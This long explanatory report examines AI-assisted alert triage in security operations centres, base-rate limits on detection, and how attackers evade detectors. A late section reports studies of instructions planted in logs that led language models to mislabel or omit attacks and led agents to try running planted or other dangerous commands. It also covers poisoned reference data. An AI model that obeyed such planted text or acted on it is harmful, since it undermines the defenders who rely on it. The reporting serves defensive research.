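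Analysts' everyday use of AI raises the same question. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's SOC and built an AI assistant much like the agent that investigated the SteamCleanup alert. An analyst still decides how to close each ticket. When analysts used the assistant over the last four months, they reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, compared with how long they remembered the work taking by hand.

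Banstola and colleagues found that analysts used the assistant most when they could easily check its work. Adding a screenshot of each web page it had consulted helped. This agrees with experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool*, in which explanations could increase over-reliance but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. However, reusing an AI's report is not evidence that the report was right. Analysts became more comfortable trusting the assistant as they customised it, and a wrong report may be harder to spot when it looks familiar.

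### How well do analysts do alone?

An AI that makes mistakes may still do better than tired people working under time pressure. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in a German-speaking country on six cases from their own organisation. The analysts had 30 minutes for all six cases and could use their usual tools, but no AI. They decided whether each alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

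The 12 analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but also gave a correct explanation in only 22 (31%). When a developer's ordinary activity set off alarms, 11 of them correctly called it harmless, but only one could say why. Another analyst justified dismissing an alarm by writing that the system had blocked the action, so there was no problem.

These analysts recognised the two real threats 79% of the time and called the four harmless cases threats about 10% of the time. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 8, a rough measure of how well they detected threats. The control group in Microsoft's trial had a ratio of little more than 2, on a different task. Neither group could pick real attacks out of a queue where 1 alert in 10,000 is real, so the base-rate limit applies to people too.

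Six cases are too few to measure these rates well, and the correct answer to one of them is uncertain. The paper lists a Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but describes it in a footnote as a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy falls from 83% to 75%. The analysts also worked without the colleagues they would normally consult.

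Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the list of the company's machines. They had not found it in the five minutes or so they had for each case. The university's assistant is good at finding this kind of information. But an analyst who can't explain a correct decision may also struggle to see what is wrong with an AI's explanation, especially when it is fluent and detailed.

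### How much authority do teams give AI?

Most teams use AI, but few let it act alone. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey by the training organisation SANS, reports that 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning in their SOC. Only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow, which leaves many analysts consulting AI with no agreed way of checking its answers. Crowley considers an analyst who trusts a tool to be a bigger risk than a bad tool.

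In the Prophet Security survey by Kohgadai, about 100 teams already using AI reported what they let it do. At 57% of them, a person must review every verdict before an alert closes. AI only sorts alerts at 13% of the teams, recommends actions for a person to carry out at 44%, carries out low-risk actions itself at 30%, and carries out medium-risk ones too at another 13%. None gave it full autonomy. Other surveys give somewhat higher figures. In Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, 14% of security professionals said that AI could take some remedial actions with no human involved. All of these companies sell AI security products, and their survey questions differ.

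Online discussions among practitioners are even more cautious. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Triage and incident response were the most discussed uses of language models. But among people who said they already used the models, more used them to write scripts, search queries and reports, where mistakes are easier to notice. Only five posts described handing whole classes of work to AI, including one in which the system could cut off machines and disable accounts by itself.

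Nath and colleagues found that Reddit users liked the speed of these tools but distrusted their reliability. One senior analyst said the time to triage an alert had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than 2. Another user said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as dealing with incidents. Reddit users are anonymous and probably keener on new technology than most of their colleagues, and AI has improved since these posts.

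In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), about two-thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Even so, 37% were confident in letting AI triage alerts without human review. Bromiley, who also works at Prophet Security, recommends "verifying in proportion to what being wrong costs you" in an interview for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*.

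Few teams collect the numbers they would need to do that. In Bromiley's survey, 45% of respondents tracked the time or money that AI saved them, while 25% tracked the share of real threats it caught and 17% tracked its false-alarm rate.

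## Can combining evidence get round the limit?

Nearly all the calculations so far treat each event or alert as a separate decision, whether a person or an AI makes it. But an intrusion usually leaves more than one trace. *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an employee who follows a link in a phishing email and infects a laptop. Detectors might report a link to a newly registered website, a download from a server with a self-signed security certificate, a program with compressed code, and a laptop that contacts an outside server at regular intervals.

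Each report has an innocent explanation. A start-up may have just launched its website, a developer's test server may not have a proper certificate yet, companies compress programs to protect their code, and many programs check for updates every hour. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when all four reports come from one laptop in one afternoon.

This is the best argument that detectors can meet Axelsson's requirement. On his network, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of about 50,000 for half of all alarms to be real, but no single sign needs a ratio near that. If each of the four signs is 20 times as common in attacks as in harmless activity, and they occur independently, their combined ratio is 20 × 20 × 20 × 20, or 160,000, and about three-quarters of the alarms would be real.

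### Choosing what to judge

Axelsson called the question of how much data a detector should judge at once the "unit of analysis" problem. With a larger unit, attacks make up a much larger share of what the detector judges. Suppose his office has 50 machines and suffers one successful break-in a year, during which the intruder works on one machine for a week. A detector that judges single events makes 36.5 million judgments a year. If it judges each machine once a week, it makes only 2,600, and one of those covers the intrusion.

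Combining a week of events from each machine gains almost nothing if the detector flags any machine with at least one suspicious event. Each machine produces about 14,000 events a week, so with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per event, about 13% of harmless weeks would contain a false alarm. The team would get about 340 false alarms a year, compared with 365 from judging single events.

Combining evidence helps by requiring several signs before raising an alarm. Suppose the team gets an alarm only when a machine sets off the detector three times in a week, and harmless detections occur at random. Only about 1 harmless week in 2,400 would produce a false alarm, or roughly one a year. An intruder who caused 20 events, each with a 70% chance of detection, would almost certainly set off the detector three times. About half of the team's alarms would then be real, with no improvement in the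 detector itself.

But harmless alarms don't occur at random. A software update or a coding agent may set off the same rule several times in an hour. If a tenth of the 365 false alarms came in bursts of three, the team would get about 12 more false alarms a year, and precision would fall to about 7%.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

The same problem affects systems that check alarms in stages. Suppose a detector on Axelsson's network catches both attacks each day and flags 1 in 1,000 harmless events. It raises 100 false alarms a day, so its precision is 2%. The team then adds a filter that examines only these alarms. If the filter keeps both real alarms and passes 1% of the false ones, one false alarm a day remains and precision rises to 67%. The detector's likelihood ratio is 1,000 and the filter's is 100, which multiply to 100,000.

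The 1% must apply to harmless events that the detector has already flagged. If the filter was trained on the same logs as the detector, both may flag an unusual but legitimate maintenance script.

| Share of the detector's false alarms that the filter passes | False alarms left per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 67% |
| 5% | 5 | 29% |
| 30% | 30 | 6% |
| 100% | 100 | 2% |

The likelihood ratios of the detector and the filter, measured separately, can be multiplied only if the two programs' errors are independent. This means that a harmless event that triggers the detector is no more likely than any other harmless event to pass the filter, and an attack the detector misses is no more likely than any other attack to be missed by the filter. If the filter passes 30% of the detector's false alarms, its likelihood ratio on the detector's alarms is only about 3, even if it was 100 in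 a separate test on ordinary events.

Adding more filters may not help. Suppose 29 of the 100 false alarms have a cause that would fool any program reading these logs. A third and fourth filter would still leave those 29, so precision would stay below 7%.

The way a system combines its checks also affects how many attacks it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose three independent checks each flag 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless alerts. A system that requires all three to agree would flag only about 1 in 8,000 harmless alerts, but it would also flag only 73% of attacks. A system that requires just one would flag 99.9% of attacks and 14% of harmless alerts. CORTEX, the triage system that Wei and colleagues built, uses the second rule, so it misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms.

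ALERT-BENCH provides the best available estimate of how well a language model filters alerts. In its test, the AIDA design passed 1.2% of harmless alerts, close to the 1% in the example. That rate already reflects some errors the model shares with the detection rules, since every harmless alert in the test had wrongly triggered a rule, but it could be much higher on a harder queue.

Several runs of one model seem to share errors. On ALERT-BENCH, a single investigation wrongly escalated 15 of 1,022 harmless alerts, and a majority vote of three investigations wrongly escalated 3. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have wrongly escalated fewer than one on average. These numbers are small, but Tsegai and colleagues also cite studies in which agents that could see each other's answers tended to conform to them, and an early error spread through their shared record. This is why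 AIDA's Adversary can't see the Strategist's reasoning, but both agents still run on the same model and read the same logs.

### Waiting for another signal

A simple way to get more evidence is to wait. Suppose thieves control 1 account in 10,000, and a thief sets off an alarm on half of all days while an honest user sets one off on 1% of days. Each day with an alarm multiplies the odds of theft by 50. The odds are about 1 to 200 after one such day, 1 to 4 after two, and about 12 to 1 after three.

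A day without an alarm is also evidence, and it roughly halves the odds of theft. A "three strikes" rule ignores this because it counts only alarms. Under these assumptions, about 70% of honest users would reach three strikes within a year.

The simplified waiting policy in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* did better than strike rules in simulations. It also did better than another common policy based on Bayes' theorem.

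Waiting works only if later alarms add information. If an administrator's nightly maintenance always sets off the same rule, the tenth alarm adds almost nothing to the first. Waiting also gives an intruder more time, and some attacks, such as the Bitcoin miner at NCSA, set off only one alarm.

### Linking alerts by cause

Instead of just counting alarms, some systems use provenance records to look for signs that one attacker's actions would have caused.

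Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018) built such a system, HOLMES, on the observation that an intruder's steps depend on one another. For example, a program that searches a network for confidential files is often one the intruder installed earlier. HOLMES compares logs with known attack techniques and links two matches only if information flowed between them. It then assigns a severity to each of seven stages of an attack and multiplies the severities to get a score, with slightly more weight on later stages. Reading data from an untrusted address scores about 2 on its own. In one staged attack, a malicious website installed a program that ran commands, sent out data and was then deleted, and this sequence scored more than a million.

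Professional testers staged nine attacks on seven machines. The highest score for harmless activity was 338, and the lowest for an attack was 608. Any threshold between the two would have caught every attack with no false alarms, but the researchers knew this only after seeing the scores.

Their next test was more convincing because they fixed the threshold before a two-week live exercise and did not know what attacks the testers had planned. They noticed no missed attacks, but HOLMES raised some false alarms when administrators logged in from addresses it treated as untrusted. It added up the severity of everything the administrators did in those sessions, so one harmless cause produced several apparently separate signs. HOLMES raised no false alarms in another two weeks of ordinary activity. At the live threshold of 1,378, however, the weakest attack from the earlier test, which was incomplete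 and did no harm, would not have raised an alarm.

Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019) used provenance, the record of events before and after an alert, to sort alerts from a commercial detector in *NoDoze*. Ransomware viewed alone resembles a program that makes ZIP files, because both read and write many files quickly. The events before and after may differ. For example, the ransomware might have come from an email attachment. NoDoze scores each step in an alert's history by how rarely it has happened in the organisation before, and combines the scores of neighbouring steps.

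The researchers tested NoDoze on 191 computers in daily use at NEC Labs America, where they also ran 50 attacks over five days. The commercial detector raised 364 alerts, of which 50 were real, one for each attack, and 314 were false. At a threshold that kept all 50 real alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false ones, which raised precision from 14% to about 50%. Real alerts were therefore only about 6 times as likely as false ones to pass the filter, a likelihood ratio of about 6. In a queue where 1 alert in 10,000 was real, the same filter would raise the share of real alerts to about 1 in 1,600.

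Hassan, Bates and Marino (2020), in *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, went further by judging linked groups of alerts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches individual computers for suspicious behaviour. Over a week, Symantec's EDR software raised 58,096 alerts on 34 of its own computers, and 1,104 of them (1.9%) came from attacks that testers had staged. The researchers' system, RapSheet, linked the alerts into 681 groups, of which 5 were true alarms.

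Grouping the alerts lowered the share that were real, from 1.9% of alerts to 0.7% of groups, because each attack had caused many alerts. But it left analysts with 681 groups to review instead of 58,096 alerts, and each group contained much more evidence than a single alert. RapSheet then scored each group by whether its alerts followed the usual order of an attack. At a threshold that kept all five attacks, about 15 false groups remained, so about a quarter of the flagged groups were real.

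RapSheet's developers also tried multiplying the severity scores of all the alerts in a group, after removing duplicates. This gave an area under the ROC curve of 79%, against 99% for the score based on the order of the alerts. Harmless software can set off many related alerts, and multiplying their scores treats each one as new evidence. Harmless software is probably less likely to set off alerts in the order of an attack.

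These results are promising, but the test was small. Three of the five real groups came from slightly different runs of the same attack, and the researchers chose the threshold using the same five groups. At the same rate, a company with 10,000 computers would get about 4,400 falsely flagged groups a week. If it suffered one real attack a month, about 1 flagged group in 19,000 would be real.

Tracing the history of alerts also has practical obstacles. *Carbon Filter* (Inam, Oliver and colleagues, 2025) reports that tracing one alert can take over a minute, while a single EDR customer can face tens of millions of alerts a day. At a minute each, 10 million alerts would keep about 7,000 copies of the tracing program running 24 hours a day. *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2026) notes that most academic research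 used detailed logs from Linux and similar systems. Tracing is much harder on Windows, where the graphs contain far more noise, and harder still with the less detailed logs that commercial EDR software collects.

### Grouping alerts that look alike

Another approach lets an analyst make one decision about many similar cases. Van Ede and colleagues built DeepCASE, which looks at each event along with up to ten earlier ones on the same device in the past day. A neural network learns which of the earlier events help predict the latest one. DeepCASE then groups similar sequences, an analyst checks a few from each group, and the software applies the analyst's decision to later sequences that match.

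On five months of events from 20 organisations, DeepCASE cut analysts' manual work by 90.5% and underestimated the risk in less than 0.001% of cases. Even so few errors could hide most of the real attacks if attacks were as rare as at the managed security provider, where 1 alert in 85,000 came from a successful hack. An error rate just under 1 in 100,000 would be enough to hide about five out of six of them if every error fell on a real attack. The overall rate does not show how many attacks DeepCASE would hide, because that depends on which cases it gets wrong.

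Carbon Filter also groups similar alerts. In an earlier paper of the same name, Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) used clustering and fast search because tracing each alert was too slow. Grouping saves the most work on harmless triggers that recur every day. It adds no evidence about any one alert, so an attack that looks just like a harmless group will get the same decision.

### Following a thief from account to account

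Hopper, Dropbox's login detector, has been tested on far more activity than the provenance systems and shows how the choice of unit can help. Suppose an intruder controls Alice's laptop, logs in to a shared server as Alice, finds Bob's password there and uses it to reach a server Alice can't access. The log contains one login by Alice and one by Bob, and neither looks suspicious.

Hopper links logins that pass through the same machine within 24 hours, the longest session Dropbox allowed. If Alice logs in from her laptop to one server, and Bob's account then logs in from there to a second, Hopper infers that Alice's laptop may be behind Bob's login. It raises an alarm only if Alice has not used the second server in the past month. Ho and colleagues required both a change of account and a new machine because an intruder usually needs both, while an employee should rarely show either. Flagging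 every login with a new combination of user and machines would have raised over 24,000 alerts in 15 months, many of them about people covering for colleagues or returning from a long holiday.

Choosing which logins to judge made the task easier. Dropbox recorded 784 million logins in those 15 months, but most were side effects of tasks such as printing, or came from automated processes. Removing these left 3.5 million. Hopper's false-alarm rate was about 1 in 800 logins, more than 100 times too high for Axelsson's network. With few logins to judge, that rate led to only 9 false alarms a day.

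In one of the harder cases, Dropbox's own testers stole an administrator's password from a server the administrator had recently used, so the logs did not show who had made the next login. Hopper still ranked the attack as the most suspicious path of the day, but only 45th for the month.

Many of Hopper's false alarms had shared causes. When the logs clearly showed a change of account, about 40% of false alarms came from administrators setting up laptops for new owners. When the logs were unclear, about half came from wrong guesses about who had logged in, often because several administrators had used the same machine.

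Hopper's effectiveness also depends on how a company manages access. Dropbox limits what each employee can reach, and from 37 of the 50 employee laptops the researchers used as starting points, an intruder could not reach a sensitive server using only familiar connections. At a company where most staff can open everything, an intruder may never need a second account, in which case Hopper would have nothing to detect.

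### Decoys

A defender can also gather evidence from decoys, which are fake machines, files or accounts that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. Harmless activity should almost never trigger them. For example, a file on a server might contain a fake administrator password that sets off an alarm if anybody tries it.

Suppose somebody on Axelsson's network touches a decoy by mistake once every two years, or once in 73 million events. If there is one successful break-in a year and 1 intruder in 5 touches the decoy, it would raise about two real alarms and five false ones in ten years. About 29% of its alarms would be real, and the team could easily investigate all of them. The decoy's weakness is its detection rate, because it would miss 80% of the intruders.

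A decoy machine, or honeypot, works best inside the network, because every passing scanner will touch one that faces the internet. NCSA's sources of information include a honeypot, but the alert counts that Yang and colleagues published cover only the network monitor, so they don't show how useful the honeypot was.

Coding agents may make decoys less reliable. The agent in Intezer's data that copied every password on a Mac to find one access token would probably have copied a decoy password too. If it had then tried each password, it would have set off a false alarm.

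### Facts that are not in the alert

Language-model agents could help by deciding what else to look up when the evidence is unclear. Tsegai and colleagues point out that earlier systems such as NoDoze and RapSheet can't do this, because they process evidence by a fixed procedure. An agent can also read records written for people, such as change tickets, which describe planned work on the company's systems.

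Tickets are valuable because they come from a separate source. If a maintenance script triggers a false alarm from a detection rule and a log-reading filter doesn't catch the mistake, a ticket may still explain the script. Suppose a rule flags changes to a firewall at night, and that 95% of legitimate changes have a matching ticket but only 1% of intruders' changes do. An intruder's change is about 20 times as likely as a legitimate one to lack a ticket. If administrators write tickets for only 60% of their changes, the ratio falls to about 2.5. A better model would not help, because the missing information was never written down.

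Results from real organisations support this. Elastic's staff found that its agents were right far more often when they had more context than the alert alone. When Wei and colleagues gave a single agent tools for looking up users, machines and logs, what they call its false-positive rate fell from 29.8% to 24.9%. The specialised agents in CORTEX did better still, but they also made more than twice as many lookups, so it is unclear how much of the further improvement came from extra evidence and how much from dividing up the task.

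Context would remove much of the work at NCSA, but very few of the remaining alerts would come from successful attacks. If an agent recognised all the benign triggers, which were about half of the alerts, the share from successful attacks would rise from about 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 6,600. If it also recognised every failed attempt, the share would be about 1 in 3,000, and nearly a quarter of the original alerts would still be unexplained. The agent would need further evidence about these, which may not have been recorded for many of them.

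### Missing logs and stolen passwords

Evidence is often gone before anyone looks for it. EDR products commonly keep detailed logs for only a few days, according to Hassan and colleagues' RapSheet paper, so the records behind a weekend alert may be gone by Monday. Their method for discarding unneeded records let the same storage hold 2.7 times as much on average. That helps with an alert from last week, but perhaps not with an intrusion that began three months ago.

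Records can also be wrong. Hopper missed nine attacks because of errors in the login data. Dropbox had the correct details in another system, so an agent with access to both might have corrected the errors.

Filters can't recover attacks that the original detector missed. NoDoze examines only existing alerts, and its developers say it can't help if the detector raised no alert. If a detector and a filter each catch 90% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they catch 81%.

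The hardest intruders to catch are thieves with a working password, like those in the four NCSA attacks that caused no network alerts. If the thief does only what the owner normally does, such as reading files the owner reads every day, each log may show nothing unusual. Combining the logs then doesn't help, because the thief and the owner would leave the same record in each.

Records outside the logs, such as a payroll clerk's travel bookings, may help distinguish the clerk's login from a thief's. But if the clerk really is in Lisbon, the bookings may make a thief's login from there look legitimate. An agent could ask the clerk, but a message to the stolen account might reach the thief, so the agent would have to phone the clerk instead.

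## How do attackers evade learned detectors?

Some attackers escape notice by luck, such as a thief who uses the payroll clerk's password from Lisbon while the clerk is also there. Others deliberately change an attack so that a detector does not flag it, which researchers call evasion.

Evasion undermines the assumption in nearly every calculation so far that a detector has a fixed detection rate. The false-alarm rate depends on harmless activity, and most people who produce it have no interest in the detector. But attackers choose what their attacks look like, so a detection rate measured on past attacks may not hold for the next one. Network activity also changes for ordinary reasons, but an attacker who knows about a detector will change their behaviour in whatever way most reduces detection. Arp and colleagues add that changes in attackers' behaviour can alter the ratio of attacks to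 harmless items, which makes a detector that can't adapt less accurate over time.

### The price of catching disguised attacks

The earlier bell-curve model of Axelsson's network gives a rough idea of how much evasion could weaken detection. When attack events scored on average 5 standard deviations above harmless ones, a detector could catch 80% of attacks with half of its alarms real. Suppose attackers learn to make their activity look more ordinary, so that the average attack score falls while the scores of harmless events stay the same.

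| Average attack score | Attacks caught at the old threshold | False alarms a day after lowering the threshold to catch 80% | Precision at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 1.6 | 50% |
| 4 | 44% | 79 | 2% |
| 3 | 12% | about 1,500 | 0.1% |

The team would get no warning of the change. If the average fell to 3, the team's daily alarms would drop from about three to about two, as if attacks had become rarer. If the team found out and lowered the threshold, it would catch 80% of attacks again but would have to check about 1,500 false alarms a day. A better model using the same data might not help, because attacks and harmless activity would overlap more in that data.

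### Imitating normal activity

The best-known form of evasion is the mimicry attack, which does its harm through a series of actions that the detector has learned to accept as normal. Wagner and Soto (2002) named it in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* and tried it on pH, a detector of unusual system-call sequences much like the ones Warrender and colleagues studied. They modified an existing attack program so that pH did not detect it.

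They assumed that the attacker knew how the detector worked and most of what it accepted as normal. They thought this was realistic because the design of any popular detector will leak, and because programs behave much the same on similar machines, so an attacker can learn what is normal from another computer. They also assumed that the attacker could take over a program without being noticed, which they admitted is not always possible. The attack could use only behavior that the detector accepted as normal. A stricter detector would have left the attacker fewer options, but it would presumably have raised more false alarms.

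Wagner and Soto did not test signature detectors, because an attacker can usually get past one by varying the attack slightly. Axelsson had expected this, since vendors can't keep a commercial detector's signatures secret. Hand-written rules still seem to have this weakness. *Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (2026), a review of detection on individual computers, cites an analysis in which small changes to an attack could evade many publicly available rules.

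Goyal, Han and colleagues tested mimicry on five provenance-based detectors in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023). They left each attack unchanged but surrounded it with activity that looked ordinary. All five detectors missed every disguised attack. These detectors condense a large graph of events into a short summary, so enough harmless-looking activity can hide the malicious part.

The 100% success rate was measured on a narrow set of attacks. Of the more than 100 recordings tested, 100 were runs of the same attack, and the rest came from a single intrusion in a DARPA exercise. The attacker in these tests already controlled a program on the machine and could read its logs, but did not have to know which detector was running. However, the researchers had studied the detectors closely to design the disguises, so these relied on some knowledge of the detectors.

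They also tried a live attack with less information, in which the attacker could not read the logs and had to guess which websites the user normally visited. The attack completely fooled two of the three detectors. The third also raised no alarm, but it ranked some of the fake activity among the most unusual on the machine.

Newer detectors seem harder to fool in this way. The published disguises modestly lowered the overall score of the detector in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) but did not hide the attacks. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable results under the same disguises. However, these disguises were designed for older detectors, and a determined attacker would design new ones. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban also find that older evasions are less effective against detectors that judge individual programs and files in context, but research on evading those detectors continues.

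### A commercial product in 2019

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security firm, published a way to disguise malware from Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify program files. Skylight analysed the product and found that its model relied too heavily on certain details. By exploiting this, the firm could make malicious files look harmless without rewriting the malware.

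Skylight said the method worked on all of the top 10 malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that tracks software flaws, put the reported success rate at about 85% in its 2019 public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*. Cylance measured 50% in its own tests.

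Finding the weakness took expertise, but the CERT Coordination Center judged that unsophisticated attackers could exploit it with little effort. Even at Cylance's figure of 50%, the product would have missed at least half of the malware disguised this way. Its false-alarm rate would not have changed, so tests on harmless files would not have revealed the problem.

Cylance released a patch three days after Skylight published its method. The patch added checks for tampering and removed the model features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT Coordination Center still thought attackers could almost certainly evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, and advised customers to use other kinds of detection as well. It did not say in its warning whether the patch caused more false alarms. Some increase would not be surprising, since the model had less evidence to work with.

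### What real attackers bother to do

Many academic methods for fooling machine learning models use gradients, which measure how a model's output changes when each part of its input changes. An attacker can use them to find the small changes that would lower an alarm score fastest, but computing gradients normally requires a copy of the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that anyone had used gradients in a real attack.

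The researchers then looked at a security company's working detector for phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages, or about 290 a day, and experts had to sort them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found decades-old tricks that could still get past a modern model.

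*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* argues that attackers choose the working method that takes the least money and effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the paper found that only 3 of the 88 papers on attacking machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 estimated a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, likewise finds that the attacks academics study don't always match how organisations use AI.

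These arguments are strongest for detectors inside a company's network. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a real attacker can't inspect such a detector or send it test inputs, so most defences against gradient methods have large drawbacks and little benefit. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that regular retraining makes evasion even harder. Attackers can study antivirus software more easily because anyone can buy a copy.

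An attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could instead make random changes and keep those that work. According to the 2026 paper on network detectors, the most practical evasions are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues write of their main claim, that real attackers don't compute gradients, "We cannot prove it (yet)." An evasion that worked perfectly would leave no incident to record, so an empty database is weak evidence for the claim. Their argument from cost could also weaken if AI agents, which attackers already use, did the laborious parts of the work.

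### Instructions planted in the logs

Language models make evasion easier in one way, because an attacker can try to influence them with ordinary text. Server logs record much of what visitors send, including text they chose. A language model that reads those logs to sort an alert also reads any instructions the attacker put there. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured the effect in *Poisoning the Watchtower* by giving artificial logs to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They assumed the attacker was an outsider with no password who knew that a language model would read the logs but didn't know its instructions. They tried four kinds of planted text on 120 malicious logs for each of three tasks.

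Planting a blunt instruction to disregard the model's instructions never got a malicious log labelled benign, but planting a false claim of authority did so for 68% of malicious logs when there was no defence. The table gives the success rate of the most effective planted text for each task and defence.

| Task | No defence | Logs marked as untrusted data | Marked, and suspicious phrases removed | Marked, and model limited to fixed answers |
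|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the log malicious or benign | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise the log | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang report that the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers, which they call their strongest defence. That average includes the kinds of text that never worked, which an attacker would soon stop using. For labelling alerts, fixed answers were much worse than marking the logs as untrusted.

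Summaries were the most vulnerable. The model rarely called an attack benign outright, but it left the attack out or played it down. An analyst who relied on the summary would have no reason to look at the log. Pandey and Bhujang measured success only on malicious logs, so their results don't show whether the defences also caused more false alarms.

Some models are much more vulnerable than others to commands planted in logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents, which read logs to find and fix faults. Any user whose input ended up in an error log could plant a command there. When the agents were free to fix problems, the share of trials in which they tried to run the planted command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86% for Llama 3.3 70B. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran. When told only to investigate, seven models followed the planted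 commands in 2% of trials or fewer, but Llama did so in 30%.

A model that refused the planted command could still act dangerously. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to run other dangerous commands in 19% of trials with planted text, but in none of 50 trials with harmless logs. The trials used debugging agents, but a triage agent that can lock accounts or disconnect machines has similar powers.

Separate filters helped little. Shah found that Google's filter caught none of the 32 planted texts and Microsoft's caught one, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. An open-source filter caught one and also wrongly flagged one of ten harmless logs. With only ten logs tested, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

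In principle, planted instructions should be easier to catch than ordinary attacks, because harmless log entries rarely contain instructions to an AI. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the planted text in 80% of trials. A triage agent could treat such text as evidence of an attack and escalate any alert that contained it. This would add little work for analysts unless scanners and hired testers began planting instructions widely. If 1% of alerts at NCSA contained planted instructions, its analysts would have another 138 alerts a day to check.

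### Poisoned reference data

Some systems give the model past cases to compare with the new one, and an attacker may be able to corrupt those past cases. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a system that classifies each network connection by looking up similar ones in a collection of 2,000 labelled past connections. They assumed an attacker could query the system and add entries to the collection, for example through an outside feed of threat reports. The false entries were attacks labelled as harmless.

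One or two false entries had no effect. The system's F1 score was 27% on clean data, 26% when false entries made up 1% of the collection, and 17% when they made up 30%. A team that checked where its entries came from would be unlikely to let in anything near 30%.

The defence pushes suspicious entries down the list before the model sees them. At the highest level of poisoning, the system reportedly kept 57% of its original score with the defence and 62% without it, so the defence did slightly more harm than good. It also pushed down useful entries. The published false-alarm rate rose from 7.5% on clean data to 8.3% without the defence and 8.4% with it. These rates pool errors over ten categories of traffic, including cases where one kind of attack is mistaken for another, so they can't be used directly in Bayes' theorem.

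In the same study, planted instructions changed the model's verdict in 0.6% to 2.4% of trials when one of five retrieved cases contained them, and in 35% to 55% when the model saw only that case. Extra evidence from sources the attacker did not control protected the model much better than the defence did. The defence had no effect with one case and sometimes lowered the score with five.

The system was weak to begin with. On the same connections, a conventional decision-tree method had an F1 score of 68%. A stronger system might resist poisoning better, or its performance might fall further.

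### Flooding the queue

An attacker can also target the people who read the alarms instead of the detector. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 about electronic burglar alarms, which was to break in while the building is in normal use, because guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax when the alarm goes off. An attacker on a computer network can create false alarms rather than rely on those that happen anyway.

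Suppose a team receives 120 alerts a day and has just enough time to check them all. An attacker sets off 1,200 more that look just as serious, and then breaks in. If the team picks alerts at random, its chance of checking the one for the break-in falls from 100% to 9%. The detector still catches the same share of attacks and flags the same share of harmless events, so its laboratory results would not change.

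An attacker can set off alarms with decoys without knowing how the model works. They only need to know what triggers an alarm, which is easy to find out for widely used signatures. A detector with a daily alert limit is especially vulnerable, because decoys can use up the limit before the real attack begins.

Software can handle much of a flood of alerts because it works without fatigue and can group similar ones. But at AIDA's 11 cents per alert, investigating 100,000 decoys would cost $11,000, while setting them off might cost the attacker almost nothing. Automatically blocking the addresses behind an alert, as at NCSA, is cheaper but works less well when the alerts come from thousands of addresses. A sudden flood also alerts defenders to a possible attack, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden for months has good reason to avoid one.

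### Several detectors at once

An attacker who fools a detector still has to reach their goal, and each further step is another chance to be caught. Goyal and colleagues' disguises also added a lot of activity that another detector might notice. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, where a spammer has to get past several layers that mix machine learning with other methods.

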